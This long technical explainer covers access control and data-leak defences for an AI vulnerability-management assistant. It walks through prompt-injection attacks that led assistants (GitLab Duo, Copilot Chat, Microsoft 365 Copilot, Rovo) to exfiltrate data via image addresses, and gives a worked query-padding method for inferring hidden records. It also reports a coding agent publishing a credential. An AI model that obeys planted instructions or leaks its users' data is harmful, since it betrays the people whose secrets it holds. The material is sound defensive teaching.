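3. The authorisation server checks both tokens and whether the assistant may act for Ana. A field in her token called "may_act" can name the programs that may.
4. The authorisation server issues a new token.
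5. The software sends the new token to the database with its query. The database checks the token, applies Ana's permissions, and returns the 12 records for payments machines.

The new token has a field for each thing the database needs to know.

| Question | Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| For whom? | sub | Ana |
| Who is acting? | act | The vulnerability assistant |
| At which service? | aud | The exposure database |
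| With what permission? | scope | Read records |
| Until when? | exp | One minute after issue |

One minute is the lifetime in an example by Jones and colleagues, who leave the actual limit and most of the access policy to each organisation. A sensible policy for the database is

allowed = permissions(Ana) ∩ permissions(assistant) ∩ scope(token),

so that the assistant's wide permissions are of no use without a user who has them too. The language model never needs to see the token, because the surrounding software can hold it.

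Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation, since the assistant keeps its own identity. If the software sends only Ana's token in step 2, the result is impersonation, and the database can't distinguish the assistant's requests from hers. Ana's permissions may be the same either way, but if 300 unusual queries turn up in the log, the company will want to know whether she or the assistant ran them.

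If an agent requests several permissions at several services in one request, each permission applies to every service in the request. To file the tickets, the agent has to read from the exposure database and write to the ticket system. A single token for both jobs could allow it to read and write in both systems, which would let it change exposure records. Separate token exchanges, one for each system, give the agent only the two rights it needs.

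The new token is also independent of the old one, so cancelling Ana's login doesn't cancel a token issued a moment earlier unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. This hardly matters if the token lasts one minute. An agent that runs at night is riskier because its user isn't logged in, so it needs a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new tokens. The agent Dana set up before the contract ended would work this way, and the authorisation server should check the contract's end date at every renewal.

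Agents can also pass work to other agents. If the assistant asks a scanning agent to test pay-03, the scanning agent's token lists Ana as the user, the scanning agent as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues forbid services from basing access decisions on earlier actors, so the list helps investigators but doesn't restrict access. A company that doesn't want the assistant to start scans has to make the authorisation server refuse the token exchange.

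### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many AI applications use to reach their tools, also uses OAuth. An MCP client is the part of the application that sends requests, and an MCP server is the program that offers the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the 28 July version, describes what happens when a client contacts a protected server without a token. The server's refusal includes directions for finding the authorisation server, and should also list the permissions the client needs. The user approves access in a browser, and the client then attaches its new token to every request.

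Each token works at one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The client has to name that server when it asks for the token, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. The server also must not forward the client's token to another service. According to MCP's *Security Best Practices*, forwarding tokens can let clients bypass request limits and monitoring, and can make the next service's logs show the wrong source.

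An MCP server in front of the exposure database therefore needs a second token for the database, and token exchange is one way to get one that still identifies Ana. If a developer uses the server's own account for that step, the server becomes a confused deputy, even if it checks incoming tokens carefully. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different*, written before the July version, describes highly privileged servers that act without identifying the user who made the request. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) says these set-ups usually involve several systems, and sometimes several organisations, rather than one user and one application.

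The approval step can also create a confused deputy. Some MCP servers connect to an outside service and use a single identity there for all their clients. Once Ben has approved that identity, the outside service may stop asking him for approval. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server, get Ben to click a link, and gain access in his name without an approval screen. The guidance requires such servers to get Ben's approval for each client separately, and to show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the token.

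Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions among July's major changes. A server that has to keep track of a longer job now gives the client a handle, such as a workflow number, to send back with each request. Under the security guidance, servers must not accept a handle as proof of identity and should tie it to the user named in the token. Otherwise one user could guess a workflow number and open another's half-finished repair list.

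Two features of the specification are less consistent with least privilege. First, a client that needs more permission should request a new token that also includes its existing permissions, so its earlier tools keep working. An agent that runs all day could therefore end up with a much broader token than its current task needs. A company can avoid this by starting each task with a fresh token, though users will then see more approval screens. Second, authorisation is optional. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the client are meant to take their credentials from the machine's settings, so their access depends on whichever key is stored there.

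### Flaws in the software built on it

Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported on 25 November that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in MCP software. Five flaws that the firm had made public had fixes, but many that it had reported privately still awaited them. Its researchers bypassed authentication checks in an MCP server for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and carried out unauthorised operations in a test cloud account. AWS had confirmed that flaw on 27 October and recommended an upgrade. Three other flaws, in a tool that connects assistants to software repositories, could expose private source code and login credentials in some set-ups. Noa Hen, the firm's co-founder, attributed the problems mainly to how developers had implemented MCP, not to the protocol.

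An earlier flaw in the same AWS server shows how an implementation can leave a good policy unenforced. Users can configure the server to block certain operations, and at startup it loads the data it needs to enforce this. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) explains that if loading failed, the server skipped the policy check on every request for as long as it ran. A vulnerability assistant that can't load its rules should refuse all requests.

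Security tools have had similar problems. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) describes a flaw in a plugin for its AI code-review service that might have let attackers obtain a scanned project's private source code, including any credentials in it. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) counts 118 MCP servers among the affected tools, so Alt Security's findings don't look isolated.

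NIST is still developing its advice on agents. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to prevent or limit prompt injection (NIST, 2026). Galluzzo (2026) mentions more than 600 formal responses and a planned project to demonstrate these methods in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract for a conference session on 10 November. Until the project's results are published, companies building agents will have to choose among the existing standards themselves.

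### A planted instruction in a bug report

Suppose the maintainers add Ben to the embargo list for CVE-1900-0042, which lets him read that report as well as the exposure records. The company also accepts bug reports from the public. An outsider files one that looks ordinary but contains a hidden instruction to find embargoed reports and send them to an external address.

Ben asks an agent to summarise the day's bug reports. One of them contains an instruction to send out an embargoed report, and the model follows it. The agent's software exchanges Ben's token for one that opens embargoed reports, and the database confirms that Ben may read this one. Each permission check gives the correct result, and the agent sends the report out.

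This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads as if its user had given them. The agent has become a confused deputy again, this time with Ben's permissions. The attack is possible because the model receives the company's instructions, Ben's request and the bug reports in one context window and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey.

A vulnerability assistant is unusually exposed to prompt injection because outsiders write so much of what it reads. Anyone may read the 900 public advisories, but someone could plant an instruction in one of them. According to Mu and colleagues, planted text must resemble the expected question closely enough for the search to find it, and must then mislead the model. An attacker can easily meet the first condition with a bug report about payments servers.

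Better models will follow fewer of these instructions, but the planted text stays in the tracker, and the attacker gets another attempt each time an employee's question brings it up. By the same calculation as for repeated questions, if a model follows the instructions once in every 1,000 readings, the attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 readings.

### What researchers got out of real assistants

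In May 2025, Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* described an attack on Duo, the AI assistant in GitLab, a platform where developers store code and track bugs. Duo could access whatever its user could. The researchers hid instructions in source code, comments, commit messages and the descriptions of bugs and proposed changes, and Duo followed them in every case.

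In the full demonstration, the victim asked Duo an ordinary question about a file in a public project. A hidden instruction in the file made Duo fetch code from a private project that the victim was working on and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the researchers' server.

Only source code left GitLab in that demonstration. Legit Security says the same method could have been used on confidential bug entries, including one about an undisclosed flaw, but doesn't report trying it. The firm reported the attack to GitLab on 12 February 2025. GitLab then stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point outside GitLab's domain, and confirmed to the researchers that it had fixed both the display flaw and the prompt injection.

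Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, rated 9.6 out of 10, that could let an attacker take source code and secrets, such as access keys, from private repositories. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* adds that the researcher, Omer Mayraz, leaked zero-day bugs. That makes it the closest of these cases to theft from a vulnerability assistant, although it was a demonstration and isn't evidence that criminals obtained embargoed reports.

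According to Willison in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, GitHub had blocked untrusted domains in response to an earlier leak through images. Mayraz got past the browser's restrictions by sending the data through GitHub's own infrastructure. GitHub responded by turning off all images in Copilot Chat, on 14 August 2025 according to the software company MintMCP.

The security firm Aim Security found a comparable flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it named EchoLeak and disclosed in June 2025. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing a hidden instruction. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search could retrieve the email, and the instruction could make the model put other data from the context window into an image address. A Microsoft service that the page was allowed to contact then passed the data to the attacker. The flaw could expose anything Copilot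 had fetched for that employee, such as emails, documents and chat messages, which could include an embargoed vulnerability report from their mailbox. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers.

Researchers have kept finding leaks in these products. In June, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported a flaw that exposed company files and login codes. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covered another chain of flaws, which Microsoft patched. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods of attack. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that used Rovo, Atlassian's AI agent, to send out tickets from Jira, where many companies record their bugs. The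 attack worked despite a setting meant to control web searches across the organisation.

### Closing the ways out

In *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, Willison identifies three things the GitLab attack depended on: access to private information, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. A company can defend itself by removing any one of them, whether or not the model notices the planted instruction.

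The easiest measure is to split the work between agents according to the data each task needs. Summarising bug reports from the public doesn't require embargoed reports or exposure records, so the company can give that job to an agent with no access to either. A planted instruction could still spoil the summary, but the agent would have no secret data to send out.

Some jobs do need both. To decide whether a new bug report describes the same flaw as CVE-1900-0042, an agent has to read the two together. For these the company can close the outbound channels:

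- The application shows answers as plain text, without images or clickable links.
- The agent can't open web pages, so it uses the company's stored copy of the public advisories.
- A firewall blocks connections from the agent's machine to anything except the few internal services it needs.
- The email tool sends only to addresses on a fixed list.

Trusted services need the same scrutiny as outside ones, because the data in the Copilot Chat and EchoLeak attacks went through the vendors' own systems. Data can also leak through an internal ticket if Dana can read it. The main drawback is that the agent can't look up this morning's news about a flaw, and someone has to keep the stored advisories up to date.

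### Labels that follow the data

Closing every channel is too strict for an agent that is supposed to send messages. Information-flow control allows some messages and blocks others based on labels that ordinary software attaches to each piece of text. One label records who may read the text, and another records whether it comes from a trusted source. As with saved answers, anything the model writes gets the strictest labels among its sources.

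For a message m to a set of recipients R, written and sent on the basis of everything in the context c, the rule is

send only if R ⊆ readers(m) and c is trusted.

The two parts catch different problems. Suppose the agent has read the outsider's bug report and the embargoed one.

| Text | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report from the public | Everyone | No |
| Report on CVE-1900-0042 | Ben and Chen | Yes |
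| Message written from both | Ben and Chen | No |

If the agent tries to send the message to an outside address, the software blocks it because the recipient isn't a permitted reader. If the agent tries to send it to Chen, who is a permitted reader, the software still stops it because the outsider's text may have prompted the message. Ben can then decide whether to send it.

A simple version of the trust rule makes an agent almost useless, because reading one public bug report taints everything it does afterwards. FIDES, a design Microsoft researchers published in 2025, reduces this problem by hiding text from the main model. When a tool returns an untrusted bug report, the software stores it and gives the model only a name for it, such as "report_1". The model can use that name to add the report to a ticket without reading it. If the task depends on the contents, a separate model without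 tools reads the report and returns an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published the same year, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted text. One model receives only Ben's request and turns it into a short program, for example to fetch today's bug reports, summarise each one and show Ben the result. A second model, again without tools, writes the summaries. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before each action. A planted instruction can change the wording of a summary, but it can't add a step that opens the embargoed report, because the program is already fixed.

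In published tests on AgentDojo, which covers everyday tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text per task, which makes it slower and more expensive. That tradeoff seems reasonable for an agent that handles embargoed reports. However, the tasks didn't involve vulnerability data, and an analyst's work may be harder to plan in advance. If Ben asks the agent to investigate a bug report and do whatever it recommends, the plan depends on untrusted text, and a design like CaMeL has to refuse or ask him.

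The guarantee also applies only to what the rules cover. A planted passage might cause the summarising model to describe a critical flaw as minor, and Ben would then read a false summary that broke no rule. Legit Security got GitLab Duo to present malicious code changes as safe in much the same way. Ben should read the original report, not just the summary, before closing a ticket.

### Asking a person before sending

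The company can also require someone to approve each message that the label rule blocks. The approval screen has to show the exact text, any attachments and the recipient's full address. Ordinary software should produce the screen, because if the model described the message, a planted instruction could make it call the embargoed report a routine update.

People stop reading approval screens if they see too many. If Ben's agent sends 50 messages a day and the rules clear 48 of them, he will probably check the other two. If he had to review all 50, he would soon start approving them without reading and could easily miss the two that mattered.

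The software should block some messages without offering the user an approval button. Ben may read the report on CVE-1900-0042, but only the maintainers can decide who else may read it, so he can't authorise sending it to Ana. Exposure records belong to the company, so letting Ben approve sending them to another team is more reasonable.

### When Ana and Ben share a channel

Many companies put their assistants in chat channels, where everyone can read the answers. Suppose Ben asks, in a channel he shares with Ana, which machines need urgent fixes. If the assistant uses Ben's permissions, Ana sees exposure records for every team. The safe rule is to use only the permissions that all the members have in common:

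permissions(channel) = permissions(Ana) ∩ permissions(Ben).

Ben may now read 981 records and Ana 912, and they have 912 in common.

| People in the channel | Records the assistant may use |
|---|---|
| Ben alone | 981 |
| Ana and Ben | 912 |
| Ben and Chen | 901 |
| Ana, Ben and Dana | 900 |

An exchanged token identifies only one user, so it can't express this rule by itself. The software has to fetch records with Ben's token, drop any that at least one other member isn't allowed to read, and then pass the rest to the model.

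Ben could still paste the full list into the channel himself, but he would be choosing to share it and could first check who was in the channel.

The rule also protects against members who steer the agent. Earlier messages stay in the context window, so an intruder with Ana's login could write a harmless-looking suggestion and wait for Ben to tell the agent to go ahead. If the agent acted with Ben's full permissions, the intruder could get it to do things that Ana's account doesn't allow. The common permissions should therefore apply to the agent's tools as well as its answers.

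If Dana joins the channel on Thursday and can scroll back to Tuesday, she can read answers that the assistant wrote for Ana and Ben, which may draw on sources she isn't allowed to read. The software can hide old answers from new members who aren't allowed to read the sources, or it can start a new channel. In a channel that anyone in the company can join, the assistant should use only public advisories from the start.

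The assistant can share less in a larger channel, because everyone there must be allowed to see what it says. If a channel of 40 engineers includes one contractor, the assistant can share only the 900 advisories, and people may respond by leaving contractors out of discussions they need. Ben can still get his full list by asking in a private conversation. A permanent note in the channel can explain this option, because offering it only when the assistant withheld something would hint that there was something to withhold. The assistant must also not repeat in the channel what it told Ben in private.

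## What permitted answers reveal together, and how use is monitored

Ana isn't allowed to read the exposure records for the warehouse team's machines, but suppose the company lets her ask how many of them still need a fix. She has a good reason to ask, because the payments servers exchange data with those machines. Every count she asks for passes its permission check, yet she can work out from six counts which machine is unpatched.

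Inference means deducing a forbidden fact from permitted ones. Aggregation is a related problem, in which a collection is more sensitive than its parts. An intruder who reads one exposure record learns of one weak machine, but an intruder who reads all 80 may find a route from the internet to the payments servers.

Inference and aggregation can reveal secrets even when every permission decision is correct. If Dana got Ben's repair list because a developer forgot a filter, the company could find the request that the system should have refused and fix the code. With inference and aggregation, there is no such request to find. As Xu and colleagues point out, attacks spread over many questions therefore require looking at all the questions together. They count 31 such attacks among 64 attack papers, though some of these plant false documents instead of extracting secrets.

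### Finding one machine in 64

Suppose 64 of the 80 exposure records concern CVE-1900-0007 on the warehouse team's machines, wh-00 to wh-63. The team has patched all of them except wh-37. An intruder with Ana's login knows that one machine is still unpatched. To find it, the intruder repeatedly asks how many unpatched machines there are in half of the remaining candidates.

| Machines counted | Unpatched | Machines still possible |
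|---|---|---|
| 00 to 31 | 0 | 32 to 63 |
| 32 to 47 | 1 | 32 to 47 |
| 32 to 39 | 1 | 32 to 39 |
| 32 to 35 | 0 | 36 to 39 |
| 36 and 37 | 1 | 36 and 37 |
| 36 | 0 | 37 |

Each answer halves the possibilities, so the intruder needs log₂ 64 = 6 counts. A thousand machines would take only ten.

An intruder can get around a minimum group size by padding a small group with machines that earlier counts have cleared. If the assistant refuses to count fewer than eight machines, it blocks the last three questions and leaves eight candidates. The intruder can then ask about 32 to 35 together with 00 to 03, instead of 32 to 35 alone. The combined group has eight machines and gives the same answer.

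Hiding small results instead, for example by replacing any count from one to four with "few", doesn't help here, because the intruder could tell "0" from "few" as easily as 0 from 1. A refusal is safe only if it depends on the question and not on the data.

### Limits on overlapping questions

Padding works because the intruder can count the same machines repeatedly, so the company could also refuse any group that shares more than one machine with an earlier group. The intruder can get around this by arranging the 64 machines in a grid of eight rows and eight columns. Each row and column has eight machines, and no two of these groups share more than one. The row and column that each return a count of 1 cross at wh-37. This takes at most 14 counts, because if seven rows or seven columns return 0, the eighth must contain the machine.

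The rule therefore raises the number of questions needed from six to 14, but it makes the assistant nearly useless for honest work. If Ana starts by asking about all 64 machines, every later group of eight overlaps with that question, so she can't ask anything more. The system also has to remember which groups each user has asked about. An intruder with two stolen logins can get around the rule by asking about the rows with one and the columns with the other. Applying the limit to the whole company would stop this, but then one person's question could lock out everyone else.

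### What noise costs

The assistant can also add a random number to each count. Suppose this noise follows the normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. The intruder treats any answer above 0.5 as a 1, and can ask each question m times and take the average. The chance of getting all six steps right is then

Φ(√m / 2σ)⁶,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

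| σ | Usual error in an honest user's count | Intruder's chance with 6 questions | Questions for a 96% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 6 (certain) |
| 1 | Within 2, 95% of the time | 11% | 150 |
| 3 | Within 6, 95% of the time | 3% | 1,350 |

A blind guess succeeds 1.6% of the time, so noise with a σ of 3 works well against an intruder who asks each question once. The assistant can prevent simple averaging by returning the same noisy answer whenever anyone repeats a question, but the intruder can still change the padding so that the question counts as new.

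An error of six hardly matters to a manager tracking 4,000 unpatched machines, but it matters a great deal to the warehouse team's manager, who wants to know whether the number has reached zero. The intruder needs to know the same thing, so noise can't hide the answer from the intruder without also hiding it from the manager.

### Question budgets and fixed counts

Noise is more useful when each user also has a limit on questions. With exact counts, the limit would have to be very low, because five questions narrow 64 machines to 64 / 2⁵ = 2. With a σ of 3 and a limit of 18 questions, an intruder can ask each of the six necessary questions three times and has about a 5% chance of identifying the machine. The limit can reset every month without much harm if the team patches its machines faster than an intruder can collect enough answers. However, an intruder with two stolen logins can ask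 twice as many questions.

Differential privacy is the formal theory behind such budgets. Let D and D′ be two versions of the records that differ only in whether one machine is patched. With a suitable kind of noise, every possible answer satisfies

P(answer | D) ≤ e^ε · P(answer | D′).

This rule lets the two probabilities differ by up to a factor that the company chooses, whereas non-interference required them to be equal. The values of ε add up over questions. If each question has an ε of 0.1 and Ana's total is limited to 1, she can ask ten questions, and any set of answers is at most e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely if the machine is unpatched as if it is patched.

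For a company of this size, the better solution is probably to stop users from choosing the groups. Each morning, the system can publish one exact count of unpatched machines per team and show everyone the same figures. Users then learn nothing more by asking again or pooling answers with a colleague. They can still infer some things from changes over time. If the count rises from zero to one on the day the warehouse team installs a new machine, anyone who knows about the installation can guess which machine is unpatched. The company can leave very small teams out of the list, but should base this on the total number of machines a team has, not the number unpatched.

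Rules about counts also don't cover facts users bring from elsewhere. If every developer can see which software version runs on each server, any of them can compare that inventory with the 900 public advisories and reconstruct many of the exposure records. The company may have to restrict the inventory too.

### Whether a document is in the store

An attacker can use membership inference to find out whether a given document is in the data store from the answers alone. Mu and colleagues explain that answers tend to be more accurate and more consistent in meaning when the store contains the document. The attacker can measure that difference and set a threshold, or train a classifier to recognise it.

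Earlier attacks that tested whether a system held a particular document used odd prompts that were easy to spot. Many systems also rewrite a user's question before searching, which can ruin such a prompt. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes an attack that uses ordinary-looking questions the system can answer only if it has the document. The attack needed 30 questions per document and cost less than $0.02. Simple detectors flagged the earlier attacks' prompts up to 76 times as often as the new attack's questions. The new attack also found about twice as many of the documents that were present, when both were set to raise a false alarm on 1% of absent documents.

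Merely confirming that an embargoed report is present can be damaging, because the attacker then knows which library to examine. But this experiment started from a document, and someone looking for CVE-1900-0042 doesn't have the report, so they would have to guess the library and the type of flaw. With 12 libraries and 20 types of flaw, there are 240 possible guesses. Testing each with 30 questions would take 7,200 questions and cost under $5. It is doubtful that the attack would work as well on guesses as on real documents, but even if it did, a 1% false-alarm rate would give two or three wrong hits alongside the right one. That is still a useful shortlist, although whoever monitors the system should notice 7,200 questions from Ana's login.

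The method suits an attacker who is already exploiting the flaw, because they can write precise questions about it and want to know whether the defenders have noticed. If the assistant's answers show no sign of the flaw, the attacker can keep using it with less worry.

Access control is the most direct defence in Xu and colleagues' survey. If the search program excludes the report before searching on Ana's behalf, her answers don't depend on it, so there is no difference to measure. The attack matters when the model can see text that the user isn't allowed to see, as when a company relies on the model to keep secrets. Xu and colleagues also list two methods, S-RAG and SMA, that adapt membership inference for privacy auditing and for tracing an answer's sources. A company could likewise run the attack on its own assistant, using Ana's login and a real embargoed report, to test whether the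 filter works.

### Insiders with valid permissions

Ben is allowed to read all 80 exposure records, so no permission check will stop him if he decides to sell them. The same goes for an intruder with his login, so the company has to look for unusual use.

Bulk reading is the easiest sign to measure. If Ben normally opens about six exposure records a day and one afternoon opens 70, someone should ask him why. But a patient insider could open two a day and see all 80 records in 40 working days. Totalling the records each person opens over several months is a better way to catch this, though an analyst with broad duties will eventually open all 80 legitimately.

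Unusual hours are a weaker sign. Suppose 500 people use the assistant, and a rule about odd hours flags each honest person on 1% of 250 working days. That makes

500 × 0.01 × 250 = 1,250

false alarms a year, perhaps for one real case or none. Ben is also likely to be working at 02:00 on a Sunday when there is an emergency. Odd hours are more useful together with something else, such as bulk reading or a new device.

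Decoy records produce fewer false alarms. The company invents an exposure record for a machine that doesn't exist, includes a password that works nowhere else, and watches for anyone who tries it. Such an alarm can go off quickly. In a test described in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), one outside attacker stole 53 decoy cloud credentials from a group of bait machines over six days and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft.

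An insider might not be so hasty, so the company may also want an alarm when someone merely opens a decoy. With four decoys among 84 exposure records, a person who copies 20 at random hits at least one with a probability of

1 − (64 × 63 × 62 × 61) / (84 × 83 × 82 × 81) ≈ 0.67.

Ben knows the machines and may recognise a fake name, in which case the chance is much lower.

Decoy records can cause false alarms when people use an AI assistant. When Ben asks which machines need urgent fixes, the search program may fetch a decoy, which triggers an alarm and puts a nonexistent server on his repair list. The program should leave decoys out of ranked answers and return them only when someone opens or exports records directly. Decoys are then poor protection against an insider who only asks the assistant questions, so counts of records retrieved per user have to cover that case.

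### What an audit log has to record

Suppose details of CVE-1900-0042 appear on a public forum on 25 February, before the embargo ends. The maintainers ask whether the leak came from the company. To answer, the company needs a log entry for every question put to the AI system.

| What the log records | What investigators can establish |
|---|---|
| Time, user and device | Whose permissions applied |
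| Agent, and any tool it used | Whether the person or a program made the request |
| Every record retrieved, with its version | What the model had in front of it |
| Policy version and the facts it checked | Why the system allowed the request |
| Question, answer and recipients | What people actually saw |

The investigators use the list of retrieved records to find every answer that had the report among its sources. Searching the answers for "CVE-1900-0042" isn't enough, because an answer can reveal the flaw without including the number. The record's version narrows the search further. If the forum post includes reproduction steps that the maintainers added on 22 February, answers from before that date can't be the source of those steps.

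The policy version matters because rules and embargo lists change. If the maintainers removed someone on 23 February, a check against today's list would wrongly suggest that the system should have refused that person's request on 20 February. The log has to show that the person was still on the list then. Reviewers can also use the log to tell whether a wrong decision came from a bad rule or bad data, which need different fixes.

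An insider with administrator rights might try to delete an entry. The system can make this visible by storing a hash with each entry,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the new entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash before it. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. The company has to keep a recent hash somewhere that the administrator can't reach, or the administrator could simply recompute them all.

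Like developers' logs, a complete audit log is a second copy of the restricted records. A thief might prefer it to the database, because a week of Ben's answers includes a ranked list of the most vulnerable machines. In November, NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) described an intruder who took chat history, settings and logs from 18 of the company's AI agents. Two customers' API keys had also been exposed in logs.

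The log can store record identifiers and version numbers instead of the retrieved passages, because the company can look up the text later. Leaving out the answers is harder, because investigators can use a hash to confirm a text they already have, but not to recover what Chen read. The company could encrypt the answers with a key that takes two people to unlock, and delete them sooner than the identifiers. A 90-day limit would have been too short for Mozilla, which traced its intruder's access back a year.

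### Two million prompts with traceable secrets

This monitoring covers the company's own systems. If the language model runs on another company's computers, every question also sends those computers the context window, including the records the search program fetched.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test of what happens to such prompts. HD Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company whose team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained its own planted secrets, or canaries. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the canaries as unique web links, internet names and working keys to empty AWS accounts. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use a key, and each secret appeared in only one prompt. When someone tried a secret, Dragos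 could tell which prompt they had read and which model, route and privacy setting had been used for that prompt.

The team also traced the routes in two ways. It put the address of an image on its own server into requests, so it could detect any system that fetched the image. It also sent slightly broken requests, because each company along the route added its own error message to the one it received. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

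Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers. The earliest theft began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the thief in the largest case took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The thief tested some keys within hours. Real customers' requests went through the same systems, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

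Some of the stolen requests had a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which a provider isn't supposed to keep a prompt after processing it. Moore wrote that such a setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. In the largest breach, some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived, in which case a promise not to store it later would make no difference. KBY Technologies rightly notes that Dragos's conclusion is an interpretation and hasn't been confirmed.

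Other leaks happened without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for running AI models offered the lowest prices, switched on request logging and read the requests. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. Someone posted one of the links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it.

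A fetched link is weaker evidence than a used key, because an automatic scanner may have opened the link. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the AI company MiniMax gave this explanation, saying its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests and visited some of them. MiniMax has since disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed. Automatic scanning can't account for the chat message, though, or for the people who tried to log in with stolen keys.

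The study's three breaches don't establish how common such theft is, and Dragos hasn't named the providers, so customers can't check whether they used one of them. More importantly, a canary detects only thieves who use it, so the true number of leaks could be higher. This matters especially for vulnerability data, because a thief who reads that pay-03 is unpatched can use that information without trying any key that Dragos planted.

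The providers' own announcements support the main finding. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew the no-retention label from 125 model endpoints, some only as a precaution. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the study showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Together AI's *Security event* concerns prompts that customers submitted in June and July. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that the provider had saved samples for testing and that its coding agent published a credential that gave access to them. Five of Dragos's decoys were in the stolen samples. Ofonagoro's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026) reports that a separate breach at Fireworks AI exposed some customers' chats with the AI assistant in Notion, an office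 program.

### Sending vulnerability data to an outside provider

Even if a search filter works perfectly for Ana, Ben and Chen, the provider still receives the text fetched for all three. Anyone who can read traffic there can collect exposure records from every team without any of their logins. One stolen prompt may be enough if it is from Ben's request for the full repair list.

Every company that handles a request on its way to the model can see the whole prompt and the answer. Dragos therefore advises customers to choose their providers themselves, avoid reseller marketplaces, and check that privacy settings change where requests go. Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes some of these intermediaries, but that company could still be breached. The vulnerability assistant's operators can also plant their own canaries in prompts, as Dragos recommends, and treat any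 use of one as an incident.

Before a prompt containing exposure records leaves the company, a program can replace machine names such as pay-03 with codes such as M17, then restore the real names in the answer. Someone who stole the prompt would learn that some machine at the company has CVE-1900-0007, but not which one. The program also has to replace addresses and team names, and use new codes for each conversation so that a thief can't link prompts from different conversations. The drawback is that the model can't infer anything from the real names.

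Codes don't help with an embargoed report, because the description of the flaw is the secret. The company should ask the maintainers whether an outside provider may process the report. If they marked it TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which limits sharing to the company's own staff, sending it to the provider would arguably break the agreement even if nobody stole it.

The alternative is to run a model on the company's own machines. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. Twenty embargoed reports that a few people read occasionally seem to qualify. A local model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, and the company has to secure it. NEAR AI's intruder got in through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that a company might well use to run its own model.

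If the approved assistant is too awkward to use, people may paste records into a public chatbot instead. A record that Ben pastes into a personal account bypasses the filter, the codes and the audit log. THE Journal's *1 in 10 AI Prompts Could Expose Sensitive Data* (2025) covers a study by Harmonic Security in which 6.9% of the sensitive prompts contained security data such as penetration test results (reports on weaknesses that hired testers have found). Many of the employees used free services, some of which train on what users type. The figures are nearly two years old and come from a company that sells protection against such leaks.
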